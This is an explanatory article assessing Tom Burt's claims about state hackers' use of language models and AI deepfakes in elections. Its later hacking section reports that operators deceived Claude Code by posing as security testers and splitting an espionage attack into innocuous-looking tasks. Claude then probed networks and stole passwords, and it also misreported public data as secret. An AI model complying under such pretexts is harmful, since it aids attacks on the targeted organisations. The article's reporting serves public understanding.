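# Tom Burt on State Hackers' Use of AI and Election Deepfakes

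## Who is Tom Burt, and which statements are his own?

Tom Burt is an American lawyer who led Customer Security and Trust, the Microsoft team that works against hackers and covert propaganda. He also spoke for the company on cyberattacks and election interference by governments. Between 2020 and 2024 he made public statements about how artificial intelligence (AI) was affecting both. Some were about government hackers who had begun to use large language models (LLMs), AI systems such as those behind ChatGPT that are trained on large amounts of text and can answer questions and write prose or code. Others were about deepfakes, which are images, video or audio made or altered with AI so that they appear to show something real. Microsoft published a great deal on the same subjects in those years, much of it by Burt's colleagues, so it takes some work to tell which claims are his own.

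### From litigation to Customer Security and Trust

Burt grew up in western Montana, studied human biology at Stanford and law at the University of Washington, and became a litigation partner at Riddell Williams, a Seattle law firm. He handled intellectual property lawsuits, environmental class actions and voting rights cases there, according to Microsoft's *Tom Burt*, an official biography submitted to Congress in 2019. He joined Microsoft in 1995 and ran its Litigation Group from 1996 to 2007. He later led the Digital Trust team, and then Customer Security and Trust. Posts under his name on Microsoft's policy blog start in October 2017.

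In a 2022 magazine profile, *How Microsoft VP Tom Burt protects individuals and governments from cyberattacks*, Melendez called Burt "a lawyer, not a coder", and his legal training shaped how his team fought hackers. Hackers usually control the malicious software they plant on victims' machines through their own servers and internet domains. When Microsoft seizes those domains under a US court order, the hackers lose contact with the software. Burt's team had used this method against Russian hackers since 2016, and in the spring of 2022 it seized seven domains from Russia-linked groups that were attacking Ukraine. Before the 2020 US election, it also took down more than 100 servers linked to a Russian-speaking ransomware gang, a group that locks victims' files and demands money.

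Much of the team's work was more routine. Its engineers, lawyers, investigators and policy staff checked that products met the company's internal security rules, answered law enforcement requests for customer data, and kept Microsoft within trade sanctions. They also lobbied for what the company called a Digital Geneva Convention, a proposed agreement to protect civilians from state cyberattacks in peacetime. The Digital Crimes Unit, which brings the court cases, was one of several groups under Burt, according to the World Economic Forum's *Tom Burt*. Burt said in 2023 that he also oversaw the Microsoft Threat Analysis Center, which reports on foreign influence operations, meaning coordinated, usually covert efforts to sway opinion in another country.

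### Election security before generative AI

Burt came to AI through his work on elections. In April 2018 he announced the Defending Democracy Program, which brought together Microsoft's election work. According to KBI.Media's *Tom Burt*, its four aims were to protect campaigns from hacking, make online political advertising more transparent, look for technical ways to protect the electoral process, and defend against disinformation.

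AccountGuard followed in August 2018. The service warns political campaigns and other organisations involved in elections when state hackers target their accounts. Microsoft announced an expansion of the service in Africa in November 2024, after Burt's last post for the company.

ElectionGuard is a free software kit for building voting systems whose results voters can check. It encrypts each ballot and gives the voter a code to confirm later that the count includes the ballot unaltered. Nobody else learns whom the voter chose. Burt introduced the idea in May 2019, Microsoft released the software on 24 September, and a further test followed in February 2020. On 27 September 2019, Burt appeared before the House Judiciary Committee at a hearing on election security. He appeared before the committee again in the summer of 2021 to argue against gag orders that stop companies from telling customers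 when the government has asked for their data.

AccountGuard and ElectionGuard deal with hacked accounts and doubtful vote counts, not fake video. The program first took up AI on 1 September 2020, two months before the US presidential election, when Burt and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, announced a deepfake detector and a tool for content provenance in *New steps to combat disinformation*. Content provenance means signed information attached to a media file that records who made the file and whether anyone has changed it. This was Burt's first public position on deepfakes, and it came more than two years before the release of ChatGPT and the boom in generative AI, which produces text, images, sound and video on request.

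### How Microsoft sees state hackers

Burt's claims about hackers depend on data that few other organisations have. Microsoft's software runs on customers' devices, in their office networks and in the company's data centres, and it sends back records of what happens there, such as a sign-in from an unusual place or a program that behaves oddly. Microsoft calls these records signals. On Microsoft's podcast *Public Sector Future* in October 2023, Burt said there were 65 trillion of them a day and that Microsoft employed more than 10,000 security and threat intelligence experts. The company also learns from the response teams it sends to customers after a break-in.

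Analysts search this material for attacks that share servers, code or habits. When a set of attacks looks like the work of the same people, they treat those people as one threat actor, meaning a person or group that carries out cyberattacks or covert influence campaigns and that analysts track under a name. If they judge that the actor works for a government, or on its behalf, they call it a state-affiliated group. Microsoft Threat Intelligence does this work at Microsoft. Burt said in 2023 that it was tracking over 300 state groups, most of them operating from Russia, China, Iran or North Korea. The Threat Analysis Center then adds the political context, such as why a group attacked a particular ministry in a particular month.

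Microsoft names state hacking groups after weather, and the second word of each name indicates the country. Typhoon stands for China, Sandstorm for Iran, Sleet for North Korea and Blizzard for Russia. OpenAI's February 2024 statement *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* covers five groups: Charcoal Typhoon, Salmon Typhoon, Crimson Sandstorm, Emerald Sleet and Forest Blizzard.

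Each of these labels is a judgement that outsiders can rarely check. Microsoft publishes its conclusion and some technical detail, but the underlying signals come from customers' systems and mostly stay inside the company. Sometimes a rival security firm with its own data reaches the same view, or a government indicts named officers, but often neither happens. The accused governments object. In February 2024, Liu Pengyu, the spokesperson for China's embassy in Washington, complained of "groundless smears and accusations against China", according to the South China Morning Post. Such a denial is little evidence either way, since guilty and innocent governments would both issue it. OpenAI could see what its account holders had typed, but it was not a fully independent check in that case, since it wrote that it had acted on the basis of "collaboration and information sharing with Microsoft".

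Hackers' use of AI is also hard for Microsoft to detect. A phishing message is a fake email or text that tries to trick the reader into giving up a password or opening a harmful file, and spear-phishing is writing such a message for one chosen target. Microsoft may well see the message reach a customer, but it cannot see how the sender wrote it, and fluent English could come from an LLM or from a hacker who knows the language well. The direct evidence is in the logs of whichever company runs the model, which is why the cooperation with OpenAI mattered. A group that downloads an open model and runs it on its own computers leaves no such log with anyone. So when Burt said that Microsoft was not seeing some use of AI, his statement was informative about how common and how clumsy that use was, but much weaker evidence that it did not exist.

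### Which words are Burt's

Burt signed three posts that deal with AI. The 2020 post with Horvitz is almost entirely about disinformation and focuses on deepfakes. The other two introduced successive editions of the Digital Defense Report, Microsoft's yearly survey of cyber threats, and AI is a minor subject in both. Microsoft's post of 5 October 2023 has three paragraphs on AI, amid long passages about espionage and ransomware. Microsoft's *Escalating Cyber Threats Demand Stronger Global Defense and Cooperation* (2024), dated 15 October, has two. None of the signed posts offers a developed theory of AI and state hacking.

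He also wrote the introduction to the 2023 survey, Microsoft (2023). Burt explained on the podcast that the survey combines findings from teams across Microsoft, so a statistic from the rest of the survey is the company's finding rather than his. Readers can't know how much of a signed corporate post an executive drafted personally, but Burt put his name to these posts, so it is fair to hold him to what they contain.

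Burt speaks more freely in interviews and goes further. In June 2023 Microsoft's Asia newsroom interviewed him during a trip that included the Shangri-La Dialogue, a defence conference in Singapore, and published an edited transcript. The 41-minute podcast of October 2023 is the fullest account of his thinking. He called himself "both optimistic and pessimistic" about AI because he expected defenders to gain the advantage in cybersecurity over the intermediate to longer term, but authoritarian governments to have the advantage in propaganda. Microsoft supplied the questions for both interviews, and they were friendly.

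Reuters interviewed Burt in February 2024, shortly before Microsoft and OpenAI released their findings on state hackers' use of LLMs. Newspapers including the South China Morning Post and Pakistan's Dawn carried the story, which Dawn titled *Microsoft says it caught hackers from China, Russia, Iran using its AI*. The story includes only short quotations from Burt, with less of his reasoning than the transcripts.

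Other people produced the findings, which Microsoft and OpenAI published in separate blog posts on 14 February 2024, as SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft, OpenAI release new research on state-backed hackers’ use of AI models* (2024) reported. Microsoft Threat Intelligence produced Microsoft's post, and Burt did not sign it. His remarks to the press are evidence of how he interpreted the work. On the podcast, he had described Threat Intelligence as a source of material to which his own staff added geopolitical analysis.

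Statements from the Threat Analysis Center are a little harder to attribute, since Burt called it one of his teams. Its general manager, Clint Watts, signed its publications, including one in December 2023 on Russian influence and cyber operations. Burt was responsible for the unit, but Watts's forecasts are not Burt's statements. Microsoft published its election commitments of 7 November 2023 under the names of Brad Smith, its vice chair and president, and Teresa Hutson, a corporate vice president.

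No record was found of when Burt left the job, or of any statement by him on AI after his blog post of 15 October 2024. Amy Hogan-Burney held the job by October 2025, when she and a colleague introduced that year's survey, Microsoft (2025).

### What Microsoft stood to gain

Microsoft sells protection against the threats that Burt described. Its security business is separate from Burt's team and has its own head. In December 2024 the head was Charlie Bell, who took investors' questions about the business in Microsoft's *Barclays Global Tech Conference* (2024). Burt did not have a sales title, but his appearances included some product promotion. The June 2023 interview ends on Security Copilot, an AI assistant for staff who respond to attacks. On the podcast he mentioned a new subscription to the Threat Analysis Center's reports, open to democratic governments and to businesses. He also urged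 public bodies to move to the cloud, where he said Microsoft and its competitors offered their best security. PYMNTS's *Microsoft’s New Security Chief Replaces Top Execs to Force an AI Overhaul* (2026) reported in July 2026 that the security business was developing more AI products and cutting back on some traditional ones.

Burt argued that defenders would win because AI security takes scarce experts, billions of dollars and enormous amounts of data, and he added that very few other companies might have data to match Microsoft's. The argument may be right, but it also describes Microsoft's market position, so his optimism about defence should be read with that in mind.

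Microsoft also had a stake in OpenAI. Straight Arrow News' *US adversaries harness OpenAI services to enhance cyberattack capabilities* called it "a significant financial backer" of the firm, and Burt himself said that Microsoft had built a specialised supercomputer on which OpenAI trained its models. Alarm about hackers helps Microsoft sell security products, but an investor in OpenAI would rather hear that hackers get little out of ChatGPT. Readers therefore cannot correct for Microsoft's interests by assuming that they bias every claim in the same direction. Burt's pessimism about propaganda is the hardest part to explain by commercial interest, because he said that Russia and China were far ahead of the West in propaganda, and he had no product to offer as a solution.

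Burt also had an interest in regulation, since Microsoft would have had to obey the rules he criticised. On the podcast he objected to rules that make companies report a breach within 24 hours, or even six, and preferred 72. He said responders seldom know what has happened in the first hours. He also opposed a draft European requirement to disclose actively exploited vulnerabilities before a fix was ready, because other attackers could learn from the disclosure where to strike.

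Geller (2026) wrote in *Accountability, oversight and AI* that "years of embarrassing hacks" drove Microsoft to overhaul its security. That history gives Microsoft some reason to emphasize how many attackers it faces. Burt opens his 2024 post with a figure of more than 600 million attacks a day on Microsoft customers. The total combines attacks by criminals and governments, and it includes phishing as well as ransomware.

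## What did Burt say about state hackers using language models, and has it held up?

In June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's release, Microsoft's Asia newsroom asked Burt whether AI was making cyberattacks themselves more sophisticated. "Not yet," he said. He did see governments using AI for propaganda, and he mentioned reports that criminals were using LLMs to write more persuasive phishing messages.

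The interviewer then asked why few attackers seemed to be using AI, and suggested that they might lack the computing power. Burt agreed, saying that it was expensive to build supercomputer data centres and to get GPUs, the specialised chips that run AI models. He also said that Microsoft and other companies should keep such computing away from "the bad actors".

This explanation doesn't fit well with what he had just said about criminals, because anyone with a chatbot account can use it to polish an email without needing a data centre. Burt may have been thinking of hackers training their own models, which does take enormous resources, but the interviewer had asked about any use of AI by attackers.

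By October 2023 Burt was more definite, though he had already mentioned better phishing in June. In the post introducing that year's Digital Defense Report, Microsoft stated under his name that attackers were "already using AI as a weapon to refine phishing messages". He was now referring to attackers in general, without naming a group or separating governments from criminals. He still described AI-written malicious code only as something hackers might produce.

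### The five groups of February 2024

Four months later, Microsoft and OpenAI named five state-affiliated groups and published their findings on them. The table combines the two companies' accounts of each group.

| Group | Government, according to Microsoft | What the group used LLMs for | Microsoft's view of the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest Blizzard | Russia (military intelligence) | Research on satellite communication and radar imaging, possibly for the war in Ukraine; basic scripts | Exploring a new technology |
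| Emerald Sleet | North Korea | Finding experts on North Korea; drafting probable phishing messages; reading about known software flaws; basic scripts | Support for its existing spear-phishing |
| Crimson Sandstorm | Iran (Revolutionary Guard) | Phishing emails; code for apps and websites; fixing errors; questions about avoiding detection | In line with its usual behaviour |
| Charcoal Typhoon | China | Research on companies and security tools; scripts; translation; probable phishing text | "Limited exploration" |
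| Salmon Typhoon | China | Questions about intelligence agencies, prominent people and US influence; translating technical papers; fixing code | Exploratory |

In every case, the companies shut down the accounts they had linked to the group. They had found no "particularly novel or unique" way of attacking with AI, and no significant attack that used the models they monitored closely. OpenAI added that this matched earlier tests with outside security experts, in which GPT-4 gave hackers only limited help beyond what they could get from ordinary tools. The model refused when Salmon Typhoon asked for code that might have had a malicious purpose, but most of the other requests gave little reason for refusal.

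Microsoft gave the hackers' requests grand category names, but the tasks were often ordinary, as Emerald Sleet's requests show. This group had been posing as universities and charities to draw experts on North Korea into correspondence about foreign policy. To find people to write to, it asked an LLM for think tanks and specialists who work on defence or on the North Korean nuclear programme, which Microsoft called "LLM-informed reconnaissance". Asking for draft emails was "LLM-supported social engineering", and getting help with small programs and web technology was "LLM-enhanced scripting techniques". The group also asked about publicly reported software flaws, including one in a Microsoft support tool, which Microsoft classed as "LLM-assisted vulnerability research". A graduate student in security studies might have asked for much of the same, but Emerald Sleet's identity and purpose made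 its requests hostile.

The labels can help analysts at different companies compare cases, which is why Microsoft wanted them in the catalogues of MITRE, an American nonprofit that keeps standard lists of hacking techniques. But Microsoft's list also covers "other potential misuse", and four of its nine categories, such as using an LLM to get round security features, appear in none of the five profiles. Anyone who reads the list as a record of what these groups did will overestimate them.

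Burt's "Not yet" holds up as an answer to the question he was asked, which was whether attacks were getting more sophisticated. Eight months later, Microsoft and OpenAI still had no evidence that they were. But Salmon Typhoon, a Chinese state group, was probably using an LLM around the time he answered, since Microsoft dated its experiments to "throughout 2023".

His explanation about computing does not hold up. The groups used OpenAI accounts, so they did not have to pay for a data centre of their own. In Burt's defence, the interviewer had asked why "a lot of attackers" were not using AI, and five groups are not a lot. But Microsoft presented the five as a sample and never said how many groups were using AI in total. It is also unclear whether Burt knew of any of these cases in June 2023.

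### The ban and the objections to it

Burt commented on the findings in the Reuters interview, which Arab News also carried in *Microsoft says it caught hackers from China, Russia and Iran* (2024). "We really saw them just using this technology like any other user," he said. He added that neither company had seen cyber spies make any breakthroughs.

Microsoft nevertheless announced a ban, as part of four principles that it published with the findings. It would cut off any hacking group it tracked that it caught using its AI services. It would warn other AI companies when it saw a group using theirs, exchange information with the rest of the industry, and tell the public what it had found and done. Microsoft put the number of groups it tracked at more than 300, of which 160 worked for governments. (On the podcast in 2023, Burt had spoken of over 300 state groups, which seems to have been the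 figure for all kinds of hackers.)

The ban is based on who the user is, regardless of what they ask. Burt told Reuters that it applied whether or not a group had broken the law or the terms of service, because "we don't want them to have access to this technology". This makes sense, since a rule against harmful requests would have missed most of the groups' questions about satellites and think tanks. But Microsoft can only ban groups it has recognised, and a banned group can try to open new accounts under other names.

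The ban also did not cover Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Burt defended the difference by saying AI was "both new and incredibly powerful". But Microsoft had itself compared Salmon Typhoon's questions to using a search engine, so the group could have asked Bing many of them. The ban is easier to defend as a precaution against later models than as a response to anything the companies had found by February 2024.

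Neither Burt nor Bob Rotsted, who led threat intelligence at OpenAI, would say how much activity there had been or how many accounts the companies had closed. Withholding these figures is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's fourth principle, which promises to inform the public of the "nature and extent" of such use. Without a count, readers cannot tell whether "like any other user" describes a dozen accounts or thousands. The lack of figures also made the findings easier to dismiss. China's embassy called them groundless without addressing any particular claim, and added that China favoured "safe, reliable and controllable" AI.

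Security experts tended to be less surprised by the news. In Bajak's *Microsoft says Iran, North Korea, Russia and China are beginning to use* (2024), an Associated Press story, Amit Yoran, head of the security firm Tenable, said "of course" hackers were using LLMs, and blamed the decision to release them. Gary McGraw, a computer security veteran, asked why Microsoft did not build safer models instead of selling defences against a problem it was helping to create. Edward Amoroso of New York University granted that the danger might not be obvious yet, but expected LLMs to become one of the most powerful offensive weapons of every state's military. He and Burt could both be right, since Burt was telling Reuters what the companies had seen so far.

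The American security writer Bruce Schneier (2024) argued in *Microsoft Is Spying on Users of Its AI Tools* that the companies could have found out that state hackers were using their models only by spying on chatbot sessions. Several of his readers objected. One compared the practice to an email provider scanning for spam, and another pointed out that the companies might have identified the hackers by other means and looked at their chats afterwards.

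Microsoft's account supports the second reader. Its analysts collected activity from infrastructure that they already associated with known hackers, then shared it with OpenAI, which looked for misuse of its service. This does not require reading everyone's chats. But the companies described in some detail what the groups had asked for, including a phishing email aimed at prominent feminists, and OpenAI said that it analyses how adversaries interact with its platform. Schneier was therefore right that the company running a chatbot can look at what its users type. In *Online Privacy and Overfishing*, a follow-up published on Schneier on Security that June, he treated the objection to the word "spying" as a sign of how far people's expectations of privacy had shifted.

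### Does "no breakthroughs" still hold?

For about a year and a half after the interview, most of what AI companies published agreed with Burt. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025) describes accounts with possible links to North Korea that were debugging code, and accounts probably run by Chinese operators that were using ChatGPT to look up think tanks and politicians, much as people once used search engines. The code being debugged revealed web addresses where the hackers kept malicious programs. OpenAI shared the addresses, and security firms learned to detect the programs.

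OpenAI reported similar findings in October 2025. Its investigators mostly saw hackers improving old tactics, and the campaigns did not seem very effective, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks*. But the hackers had begun to divide their work between models. One group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to plan automated phishing that it wanted to run on DeepSeek, a Chinese model. Ben Nimmo, who led the investigation, said each company therefore gets "just a glimpse" of what a hacker is doing. Burt's statement had the same limit, since it covered only what Microsoft and OpenAI had seen.

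In fact, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had detected something new a few weeks earlier. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, describes how a Chinese state group used Claude Code, a tool programmers use to hand whole coding jobs to AI, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

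A person chose each target. The group's software then split the attack into small jobs that each looked legitimate, and the operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Claude explored the target's network, looked for weaknesses, tested them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to a spy. People approved the important decisions. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

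The group got into only a handful of its targets. Claude also reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. The estimate of 80 to 90 percent comes from Anthropic alone, which has the logs and also recommends Claude for cyber defence. MITRE has since added the campaign to its catalogue and attributes it, a little more cautiously, to a "likely China nexus" group.

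Whether this was a breakthrough depends on what Burt meant by the word. The group relied mostly on free, widely available hacking tools, and Anthropic found few new techniques. The new element was that Claude Code did much of the work. Burt's phrase "like any other user" still fits in one respect, because software developers were also handing hours of work to Claude Code by then. But any user could do much more with AI than in February 2024, so the phrase was no longer reassuring.

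Microsoft's own statements changed less steadily. In October 2025 Amy Hogan-Burney, who by then had Burt's old job, and a colleague wrote that AI agents could now adapt their tactics "on the fly", as quoted in Help Net Security's *What Microsoft's 2025 report reveals about the new rules of engagement*. Agents are programs that carry out a task over many steps without constant instructions. In March 2026 Microsoft's analysts sounded closer to Burt's view. They wrote in *AI as tradecraft* that hackers mostly used AI to produce text, code or media, and that people still chose the targets. The analysts had not yet seen hackers use agents on a large scale.

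Some of this evidence was old. The Emerald Sleet example, a question about a software flaw, was one Microsoft had already published in 2024. The newer cases were also North Korean. Jasper Sleet used AI to invent job applicants, write their CVs and put its workers' faces into stolen identity documents, so that the workers could get remote IT jobs at foreign companies. Another group, Coral Sleet, was already using AI agents to set up fake company websites and test malicious programs. Microsoft's conclusion does not contradict Anthropic's, because one campaign against 30 organisations is not large scale.

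It did not stay true for long. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described a Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic considered its evidence consistent with earlier reporting that tied the hackers to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state group. AI agents ran much of the operation, from registering internet domains to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen files. When security software detected one of the group's malicious programs, the agents rewrote it. The stolen material included the software kit for a drone's vision system and more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority. Anthropic found no use of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, in any of the hacking cases it described.

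A month later, a China-linked group ran a much wider campaign using an AI hacking tool called Artex on DeepSeek and a second commercial model, according to the American security firm CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026). Sabin (2026) reported in *How AI is enabling faster, more dangerous cyber warfare* that the group targeted more than 200 organisations in 14 countries within 11 days. A human operator was still directing the agents, according to Trent (2026) in *ARTEX at Scale*. CrowdStrike had confirmed activity after a break-in at only nine organisations, according to The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026), though there may be other victims that nobody has confirmed.

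The Russian firm Kaspersky also described Chinese-linked attacks that used AI platforms, according to *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026). Google's analysts wrote in the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) on 16 November that hackers were increasingly moving from simple prompts to teams of autonomous agents, and called this a "significant threshold". Microsoft (2026) now says in the latest edition of the survey that Burt used to introduce that AI lets attackers work with greater "speed, scale, and autonomy".

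Burt's claim was therefore a fair summary of the evidence in February 2024, but it would be false today. Public evidence contradicts it from September 2025 if a single campaign is enough, and from the autumn of 2026 if the test is wide use. However, Anthropic says that it publishes its most notable cases, not typical ones. It also reported banning 832 accounts for cyber misuse in the year to March 2026, which is more than Burt was willing to disclose, but those accounts belonged to hackers of every kind, so the number does not show how common state use is. Nor does every alarming attack involve AI. Sabin found no clear evidence of it in the sabotage of supermarket refrigerators across Europe in early November, which some experts blamed on Russia. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike tried Artex himself and found it far faster than a person at probing websites for weaknesses, but he pointed out that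 it still needs a weakness to exploit.

The spread of these tools also weakens the ban that Burt defended, because the ban relies on recognising state groups. Anthropic now warns investigators that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". Otto (2026), in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, described one of Anthropic's examples, in which two Chinese undergraduates built an automated system that found more than a dozen possible unknown software flaws in a month. And a ban by Microsoft or OpenAI does not stop a group that uses DeepSeek.

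Computing now costs hackers something, though not in the way Burt suggested in 2023. According to Trent, the agents in one of the October 2026 break-ins read about 1.4 billion tokens (the fragments of words an LLM processes) for planning alone. That much computing costs money, but hackers can rent it as needed or steal it. Anthropic's September cases include a politically motivated hacker who used stolen access keys, and Microsoft now lists the theft of AI computing capacity among the attacks its customers should expect.

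## How serious did Burt think AI fakes were for elections, and what happened?

Burt's "Not yet" in June 2023 applied only to hacking. In the same answer, he told Microsoft's interviewer that governments were beginning to use AI to improve their video, image and text propaganda, and that he expected more of it. He said Russia and China had already invested heavily in networks that spread propaganda around the world, and AI was giving those networks better material.

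Burt had also started from older forms of disinformation in 2020, when he and Horvitz began their post on deepfakes with a catalogue of 96 foreign influence campaigns against 30 countries between 2013 and 2019. Jacob Shapiro of Princeton had compiled the catalogue with Microsoft's support. About a quarter of the campaigns targeted the United States, 93 percent included original content, and 74 percent distorted facts that anyone could check. Burt and Horvitz expected deepfakes to become more sophisticated, but they did not predict that one would decide an election or estimate how much deepfakes would add to existing disinformation.

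In the October 2023 post, published under Burt's name, Microsoft said attackers were already using "synthetic imagery" to improve influence operations. The post ended by reminding readers that 75 percent of eligible citizens in democracies would have the chance to vote within a year and a half. On the podcast that same month, Burt was pessimistic about propaganda.

A year later, in his last post for Microsoft, Burt gave his only known verdict on whether the fakes worked. He wrote that China-affiliated groups favoured AI images, while Russia-affiliated groups concentrated on AI audio, which they used across different media. "So far," he wrote, "we have not observed this content being effective in swaying audiences." A chart below this passage, from the 2024 Digital Defense Report, rated how much China, Russia, and Iran with its proxies used AI text, images, and audio or video, on a scale of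 low, medium or high, and gave examples. The ratings do not measure how effective the propaganda was.

The qualifier "so far" is important because the survey covered only the year to June 2024. Burt's post came out three weeks before the US presidential election, when he still expected Russian and Iranian activity to increase.

### A fake endorsement in Taiwan

Microsoft's published evidence on these fakes came mainly from its Threat Analysis Center, Clint Watts's unit. In April 2024 the center released *Same targets, new playbooks*, a report on East Asia. Taiwan's election that January was the first in which Microsoft had seen a state actor use AI content to try to influence a foreign vote. The most active group was Storm-1376, also known as Spamouflage, which Microsoft links to the Chinese Communist Party.

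One of its fakes used the voice of Terry Gou, the owner of the electronics manufacturer Foxconn. Gou had been running for president as an independent but pulled out in November 2023. Days before the vote on 13 January, a letter circulated in which he appeared to endorse another candidate. Taiwan's leading fact-checkers exposed the letter as a forgery, and Gou's campaign said it would take legal action. On election day, Storm-1376 posted videos in which a voice like Gou's endorsed the same candidate, though Gou never formally endorsed anyone. YouTube acted against the videos before many people had seen them.

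The analysts judged that the voice was probably AI-generated, since Gou had made no such statement. That is good evidence that the recording was fake, but weaker evidence that AI made it, because a human impersonator could have done the same. In the heading above the case, they wrote that AI "surges (but fails to sway)". But the Gou recordings hardly had a chance to sway anyone, and their failure reflects YouTube's speed more than how convincing they were.

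Some of the group's other work was careless. It made AI memes accusing William Lai, the governing party's candidate, of embezzlement, but wrote them in simplified Chinese characters, which mainland China uses and Taiwan does not. It also used AI-generated newsreaders made with a tool from the Chinese company ByteDance. Lai won the election.

Watts wrote in *China tests US voter fault lines and ramps AI content* (2024), Microsoft's post accompanying the report, that such content had a low chance of affecting election results. He added that China would probably keep experimenting and that its fakes "may prove more effective down the line".

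### Why simple forgeries did better

Two weeks later, Watts's unit turned to the American campaign in Microsoft's *Nation-states engage in US-focused influence operations ahead of US presidential election* (2024). The unit had been logging governments' use of generative AI for propaganda. Few of the fakes had spread widely on social media, and only a handful had really deceived people. Fake news stories carrying a real news organisation's logo drew several times more views and shares than any fully AI-generated video the unit had assessed.

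The report also describes a Russian method that does not depend on AI. A group called Storm-1516 would post a video of a supposed whistleblower or citizen journalist on a channel it had created for the purpose. Websites that seemed unconnected to the channel would then cover the story, and after days or weeks Americans would repeat it, probably without knowing where it came from.

The analysts did think AI could deceive people in some circumstances. Real footage with a little fake audio was more convincing than an entirely fake video. Fake audio generally worked better than fake video because a believable voice takes less computing power to make and gives listeners no visual mistakes to notice. They cited a fake recording of two Slovaks, the politician Michal Šimečka and the journalist Monika Tódová, that appeared during an election campaign. Burt's June 2023 list included video, images and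 text but not audio.

The setting also mattered, because crowds on social media are good at spotting fakes, while a person who hears one on the phone has nobody to point out the problem. People were also easier to fool during a crisis, or when the fake showed someone they did not know well. The analysts therefore worried more about fakes of local election workers than about fakes of presidential candidates. In Microsoft's summary post, *Russian US election interference targets support for Ukraine after slow start*, they also warned that the tool for a sophisticated deepfake in November had probably not reached the market yet.

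Iranian activity had picked up by the time of the unit's third election report, Microsoft's *Iran steps into US election 2024 with cyber-enabled influence operations*, but by then many groups were using AI less. Jackson and Conroy (2024), in *Apocalypse later?*, quote the analysts' August finding that many had "pivoted back to techniques that have proven effective in the past", such as simple edits and false labels. This is better evidence for Burt's verdict than the view counts, because the propagandists presumably had their own idea of what was working. It is still indirect, since a group might also give up a tool because it was slow or awkward to use.

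### What independent researchers counted

Burt's verdict covered only governments, but domestic campaigns, pranksters and ordinary voters can also make deepfakes. Independent counts are therefore useful to check Microsoft's findings and to capture deepfakes it was not looking for.

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, looked for AI disinformation and deepfakes that went viral in the summer of 2024. They confirmed 16 cases in the UK general election and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined, according to the IET, a British engineering institution. An earlier count by the same researchers found AI interference in only 19 of 112 national elections since January 2023, TechInformed reported. The institute later told a parliamentary committee that it had found no conclusive evidence that AI had meaningfully affected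 any election result in 2024. Misleading AI content was scarce compared with false statements by politicians and influencers, and the people who consumed it often already agreed with it.

Most of the viral fakes in Britain came from members of the public, many of whom said they were joking, according to The Strategist's *AI disinformation* (2024), an article by the institute's researchers. In an operation called CopyCop, Russia-linked propagandists also used chatbots to rewrite real news stories to suit their aims. They often forgot to delete their chatbot instructions from the published text. Few readers engaged with the articles, but Russian influencers passed some of them on to tens of thousands of people.

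In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. For instance, a California candidate who had lost his voice openly used a clone of it to talk to voters. For each of the other 39, they estimated that similar content would have cost at most a few hundred dollars to make without AI.

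Kapoor and Narayanan also collected figures on "cheap fakes", which people make with ordinary editing or misleading captions. The News Literacy Project, an American group, had found seven times as many of these as AI fakes in the US election, and in Bangladesh the ratio was over 20 to one. This fits with Microsoft's findings, although Kapoor and Narayanan compared how many fakes of each kind people made, while Microsoft compared how much attention they got.

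The best-known American case shows why the low cost of AI fakes may not matter much. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire got phone calls in which a fake Joe Biden voice told them not to vote in the Democratic primary. A street magician from New Orleans had made the recording in 20 minutes for one dollar, according to PolitiFact, and the political consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. A voice impersonator would have cost more, but probably not enough to deter the consultant.

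Kapoor and Narayanan were already sceptical about AI misinformation before this study, and their method has limits. They could only analyse cases that somebody had noticed, and they priced each fake separately, which leaves out the advantage of making hundreds of versions in an afternoon. They answer the second point by arguing that AI makes content cheaper to produce but not to distribute, so a propagandist with a thousand fakes still has to get people to look at them.

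### The 2025 figures and the 2026 midterms

The number of fakes has risen a good deal since Burt's last post. In July 2025 Microsoft identified more than 200 cases of foreign adversaries using AI to create fake content, more than double the number in July 2024 and over ten times the number in 2023, according to AP (2025). Zhou (2025), in *Microsoft: Sharp Increase in AI-Aided Cyberattacks*, reported a more than fourfold increase over July 2024. The count was not limited to elections, and it doesn't measure whether anyone believed the fakes. Some of the rise may also come from Microsoft getting better at finding them.

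American politicians brought a much larger change in the 2026 US midterm campaign. By October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated ads worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the whole 2024 election cycle. It considered the new total "almost certainly" too low, since AI is hard to detect. People's Daily Online's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) gives these figures. The story comes from China's state news agency, which has an interest in making American elections look bad, but the American outlet Truthout also reported the total. Most of the ads came from Republican campaigns and showed Democratic opponents in invented scenes, according to Walker's *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (2026). Solender's *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (2026)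 lists defaced Bibles, upscale dinners and a board game with a "Death to America" card.

The average was over $600,000 an ad. An AI video costs far less to make, so most of the money presumably went on getting the ads in front of voters. Kapoor and Narayanan had expected the difficulty of distribution to hold AI misinformation back, but a well-funded campaign can pay for distribution.

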